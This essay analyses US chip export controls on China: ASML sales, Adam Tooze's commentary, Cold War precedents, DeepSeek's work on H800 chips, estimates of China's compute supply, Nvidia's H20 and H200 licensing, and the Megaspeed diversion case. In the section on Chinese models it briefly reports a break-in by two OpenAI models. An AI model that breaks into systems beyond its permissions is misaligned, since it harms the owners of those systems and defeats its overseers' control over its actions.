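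ASML's annual reports put its sales to China at about €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, raising China's share of its revenue from 14 to 36 percent. Some of these sales were old orders that ASML could fill once customers elsewhere postponed theirs. Chinese factories were also stocking up before the rules tightened, and most of what they bought was legal. *Silicon Curtain* had warned that without the main allied producers the controls were unlikely to work for long and would hurt American companies. The allies did join, but late enough for China to buy many machines.

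Technical knowledge also gets past the controls. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the necessary light but had not yet made working chips.

China could also put pressure on the allies. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing responded by blocking exports from the firm's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

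Tooze wrote little about these negotiations. His November 2024 newsletter *Top Links 553 Wrangling over lithography machines* has an item on them, but the analysis comes mainly from another writer. The negotiations support his complaint that Washington defined its security "at a planetary level", but they also show other governments bargaining over that definition, which he largely left out.

### Two meanings of de-risking

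In Chartbook 225, Tooze did separate Europe from the United States on "de-risking", which the G7 had adopted as a common aim in May 2023. He thought the word concealed a disagreement. Germany, he wrote, wanted to spread its business more widely without reducing its trade with China or its investment there. The United States "does not welcome multipolarity for its own sake", and it wanted to cut particular kinds of trade and investment.

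Tooze's distinction between European and American de-risking is useful because a German carmaker can open a factory in Vietnam without closing one in China, while an export ban ends a sale. But he generalized from Germany to Europe as a whole. When he wrote that European de-risking could be taken "at face value", the Netherlands had just restricted exports of some of the most valuable machines that Europe sells to China. The Dutch were doing what he described as the American version, though partly at American request.

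### The Cold War comparison

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry quoted in *Circuits of War*, called the controls an "export blockade" unlike anything since the Cold War. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their Cold War restrictions on communist countries through a committee called CoCom, which worked by unanimous consent. Washington went further against China, banning nearly all American trade with it from the Korean War until 1971. The October 2022 controls cover a tiny range of goods by comparison.

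Biden's controls were much narrower than the Cold War embargo, but they aimed at a wider gap in the few technologies they covered. According to Phenomenal World's (2023) review of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of American export controls, officials in the high Cold War wanted to secure "strategic lead-times" over the Soviet Union. That goal resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022 when he called for the largest possible lead.

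The same review describes how foreign competition in semiconductors led officials in the 1980s to care about market shares as well as Soviet weapons. They hoped private profits would pay for further innovation. This gives some support to Tooze's suspicion that American officials find it hard to separate security from economic leadership, and suggests that the difficulty is older than the rivalry with China.

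CoCom also had trouble with allies. In 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave way within months. Later in the decade it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for today's officials, contrasts this experience with early press reports that Biden's controls had "hobbled" China's chip industry. China is also a much bigger customer than the Soviet Union ever was, and it controls materials that its rivals need.

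In a 2020 essay for the London Review of Books, Tooze argued that "new" was the wrong word in "new Cold War", because the United States had not won the Cold War in Asia. It had fought to a stalemate in Korea and failed in Vietnam, and the Chinese Communist Party had survived 1989. He thought Americans liked the analogy because they believed they knew how the Cold War had ended. He wanted détente, by which he meant long-term coexistence with a very different regime, without assuming that it would one day become liberal.

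In that essay he also described hawks who believed that every dollar added to China's GDP shifted the balance of power toward China. A government that believed this would have good reason to wage economic war in Wolf's sense. Biden's officials kept most trade open, so they can't have fully believed it.

### From Biden to Trump

By early 2024 Tooze was less charitable toward Biden's team. In a *Financial Times* column reposted by New Kontinent, he wrote that it had "if anything, escalated the tension" with China, despite its better manners. He thought one of the few redeeming features of Trump's first term was that the president preferred making deals with rivals to defeating them. A second Trump administration, he wrote, would inherit officials with "a much darker view of the world" than those Obama left in 2016.

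In *Trump Abroad*, Susan Watkins, an editor of *New Left Review*, sees even more continuity, and lists the embargo on advanced chips among the Trump policies that Biden "continued and deepened". This is only partly right, because Trump had gone after Huawei and lobbied against EUV sales, but the general restrictions on AI chips were Biden's. Tooze's 2020 essay traced the hardening toward China further back, to Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state under Obama, and argued that China's growth would have called for a new strategy under any president. That makes it harder to hold Biden's team responsible for the darker mood, though it may still have introduced more of the restrictions.

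The Carnegie Endowment finds that Biden's framing of the rivalry with China survived into Trump's second term with some adjustments, roughly as Tooze predicted. But the export-control bureaucracy has proved easier to overrule than he feared. The Commerce Department extended the Entity List in September 2025, a step he might have expected, and Trump suspended the extension six weeks later as part of his deal with Xi.

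## What the controls were expected to do to China's AI, and what happened

Tooze said much more about Washington's motives than about what the controls would do to Chinese AI. In October 2023 he wrote that Washington aimed to cut China off from both foreign and home-grown technology, but he did not say whether it would succeed.

A year later, in *Chartbook 328 An economics Nobel for Biden's neocon moment*, Tooze (2024) turned to the beliefs behind the policy. He discussed the prize for Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who argue that lasting innovation depends on rights and freedom. Biden's advisers had praised the winners warmly. Tooze thought this was because the administration had also bet that "Western models of innovation and research" would outperform China's.

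Tooze plainly doesn't share that confidence. He called the laureates' view of history "an unreconstructed 21st-century Whiggery", after the old British habit of telling history as steady progress towards liberty, and contrasted it with China's growth, "the greatest economic success of all time". But Acemoglu accepts that China has grown. He argues that a one-party state can catch up by mobilising resources, then stalls because it won't let newcomers destroy established firms. Tooze reports this argument but offers no evidence from chips or AI against it. He also doesn't mention that a government sure of out-inventing China would have less need to withhold chips from it.

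His later comments offer even less evidence of what he expected. Personal Learnings' *Chartbook*, an unsigned online index of the newsletter, summarises a May 2025 issue in which ChatGPT wrote Tooze a manifesto for an American revolution and DeepSeek refused the same request. That comparison concerns censorship. The index also lists admiring essays on Chinese solar panels and electric cars, but making solar panels doesn't require an EUV machine, so these essays are a poor guide to what he expected for chips. He does not predict in any of these pieces how good Chinese models or processors would become, or by when, so only the aim he described can be compared with what happened.

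### Scarcity and substitution

Chip controls can both slow and spur a country's AI development. They make compute scarce, so labs train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. But they also give companies a reason to find substitutes. Chinese companies had little reason to settle for Huawei's chips, or to spend months getting more computation out of each processor, while they could buy Nvidia's best.

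Roughly, what a lab can train depends on how much hardware it has multiplied by how efficiently it uses that hardware. A lab left with a quarter of the chips needs four times the efficiency to keep up. If it then publishes its methods, rivals that still have all their chips can adopt them and move ahead again. So efficiency can permanently make up for having fewer chips only if the methods stay secret or extra compute stops helping much.

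A chip shortage in China would lead to delayed models, rationed access and high prices for smuggled chips. If Chinese chips had successfully replaced Nvidia's, Chinese labs would train their leading models on them and not buy Nvidia's even when they could. Smuggling shows both that some chips get past the controls and that the controls hurt, because buyers wouldn't pay smugglers for chips they didn't need.

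### What DeepSeek showed

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of a hedge fund, reported that it had trained a model on the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million. The Wire China's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes this figure as a challenge to assumptions about the cost of frontier AI. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which the company priced at a rental rate of $2 each. The run used 2,048 chips, so it would have lasted just under two months. The $5.6 million excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

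DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. Within a week, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded that the controls might be accelerating Chinese AI by forcing engineers to economise. Asked whether export controls had stopped mattering, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment answered "almost certainly not". His colleagues expected cheaper AI to increase demand for computing power in the long run.

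The choice of chip complicates both readings. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with a slower link between chips. Like the A800, it was legal to sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage traffic across the slow link, and arranged the work so that calculation and communication overlapped. This is the best-documented case of a control producing an innovation, but the control restricted very little, because the H800 calculates about as fast as an H100. The run provides little evidence of how a Chinese lab would manage with the much weaker chips that were legal after October 2023.

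DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run the finished model. Together, the reports suggest that advanced chips were scarce, and that Chinese chips were good enough to run models but not to train them.

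Chinese models came close to the leading ones despite the chip shortage. In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby said that China had announced a string of models that competed with Western ones. He also said that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, had used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by two OpenAI models. The best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. The real gap may be wider, since a company can keep its strongest model in-house, and a lab with few chips can build a good model but be unable to serve it to many people.

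### Where China's chips came from

China has obtained AI chips by buying the weaker ones that Washington allowed, by smuggling better ones and by making its own. Nobody publishes reliable totals, but there is an estimate for each of the three sources.

Nvidia's H20 was the main AI chip that could legally be sold to China after October 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver about a million in 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

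These counts are misleading on their own because the chips differ so much. Multiplying each count by the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers gives a fairer comparison, in exaflops (millions of trillions of operations per second).

| Source | Chips | Trillions of operations per second, each | Total, exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H20s, 2024 | 1,000,000 | 148 | 148 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024, if all were H100s | 140,000 | 989 | 138 |
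| Huawei's output, 2025, if all were its 910C | 200,000 | about 780 | 156 |
| One American data centre (xAI in Memphis, 2024) | 100,000 | 989 | 99 |

This is a rough sum, and the true smuggling figure could be as little as a tenth of the estimate. Still, it suggests that smuggling and Huawei each mattered about as much as legal sales, and that each of the three supplied less than twice the compute of a single American company's data centre. The controls seem to have had a large effect on how much compute China obtained.

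Kessler runs the controls, so he had a reason to give a low number. Huawei also relied partly on dies made in Taiwan. CSIS reported in 2025, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through intermediaries. Each 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for a million chips. The due-diligence rule of January 2025 was meant to stop such orders.

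SMIC has still made real progress. In August 2023, ten months after the controls began, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made with DUV machines. Huawei now leads a much larger effort, which the journal American Affairs describes as a network of about 2,000 companies, with some 30 organisations working on advanced lithography. The journal reports a goal of roughly 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028.

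### Washington changes its mind about Nvidia

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 thresholds. It calculates at about 15 percent of the H100's speed but reads its memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35. To answer a question, a model has to read its weights from memory for every word or part of a word it produces, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. The H20 is therefore poor for training models but very good for running them to answer users' questions. Phenomenal World (2025) calls H20s "extremely valuable" for this reason.

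In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied the president in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it did without them. In July the administration promised licences, and in August it agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

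By then Beijing had lost interest in the H20. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In October Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

The H200, which Trump cleared for sale in December 2025, is a much better chip. It calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory, and its score is more than three times the 2022 limit. The Commerce Department set conditions on the sales in January 2026, including a cap at half the volume sold to American customers. In *How the Nvidia saga hurts China* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), the economist George Magnus describes the goal as keeping Chinese firms "hooked on key, but not the best, US chips", which he considers naive.

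Washington blocked a weak chip in April and agreed to sell a far stronger one in December, so the period since January 2025 is a bad test of Biden's policy.

### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Chinese companies could still rent the chips they were barred from buying. This was possible because the controls applied to the movement of goods, and renting moves only data. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules on overseas access in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

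Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was a large Nvidia customer. In November 2026, *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026) reported allegations that Huang's relationship with an executive linked to Megaspeed had helped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reach China. Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

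Huang resigned, AP reported on 12 November (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns*, 2026), and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. On the day he returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List over suspected diversion, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026). Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

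At $30,000 to $40,000 each, $7.5 billion would buy roughly 190,000 to 250,000 chips, more than the think tank's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. But this is an allegation, and the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) noted that no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November. The location of the chips also matters, because before the new rule the same processor was generally legal in a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant but illegal in Shanghai.

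There is other evidence of diversion. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that, according to records, blacklisted Chinese universities obtained Nvidia chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites a 2024 *New York Times* report on a market in Shenzhen where vendors described sales of hundreds or thousands of restricted chips.

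### Leaky controls or a push towards self-reliance

People who think the controls worked but had gaps see all this as a reason to tighten them. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the machines to make them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts this with Huang's warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Huang wants to sell chips and Amodei competes with Chinese labs, so neither is neutral.

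The argument that the controls leaked rests on Chinese labs having done so much of their best work on American hardware. If DeepSeek trained on H800s and went back to Nvidia after trying Huawei, its success is better evidence of a loophole in the 2022 rule than of China's ability to do without Nvidia.

The rival view is that the controls delayed China somewhat but also spurred its chip industry. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls made limited progress in constraining China's AI and high-end chips and "clearly accelerated" its drive for self-reliance. Magnus disagrees about the cause. He writes that China has wanted to lead in chips since the 1990s and has spent more than $150 billion on it, so the controls "simply underline decisions already taken".

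Magnus is right about the plan, but it also needed customers. Before 2022 Beijing could subsidise Chinese AI chips, but it had trouble persuading private companies to use them while Nvidia's were better and freely available. The controls helped change that, and Beijing's own pressure on buyers did more in 2025. Legal H200 sales offer a way to separate the two effects. If Chinese companies buy as many as both governments allow, they were using Huawei's chips out of necessity. If they turn the H200 down without official pressure, substitution has gone further than the leak argument implies.

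The evidence so far suggests that the controls made compute scarcer in China and training harder, but failed to keep Chinese models more than some months behind. Whether a lead of a few months justifies the controls depends on what one expects of AI. It is worth a lot if an early lead brings a lasting military advantage, and much less if a rival can copy each advance within the year.

### The China that had no controls

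All these judgments compare China's progress with what it would have been without the controls, which nobody can observe. Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't isolate their effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls came out, and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. Chinese companies would have ordered far more Nvidia processors in 2023 than in 2021 with or without the controls, so a rise in Chinese investment afterward doesn't show that the controls caused it. Huawei had also been preparing to do without American suppliers since 2019, and other companies stocked up before each new rule, so the effect of each control is spread over the months before and after its date.

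European companies could buy any chip Nvidia made, and they have not overtaken Chinese labs. That suggests that talent, money and a large home market matter a great deal alongside hardware. But the comparison doesn't show what DeepSeek would have built with 50,000 H100s. With that many, it might never have bothered to work around a slow link between chips.
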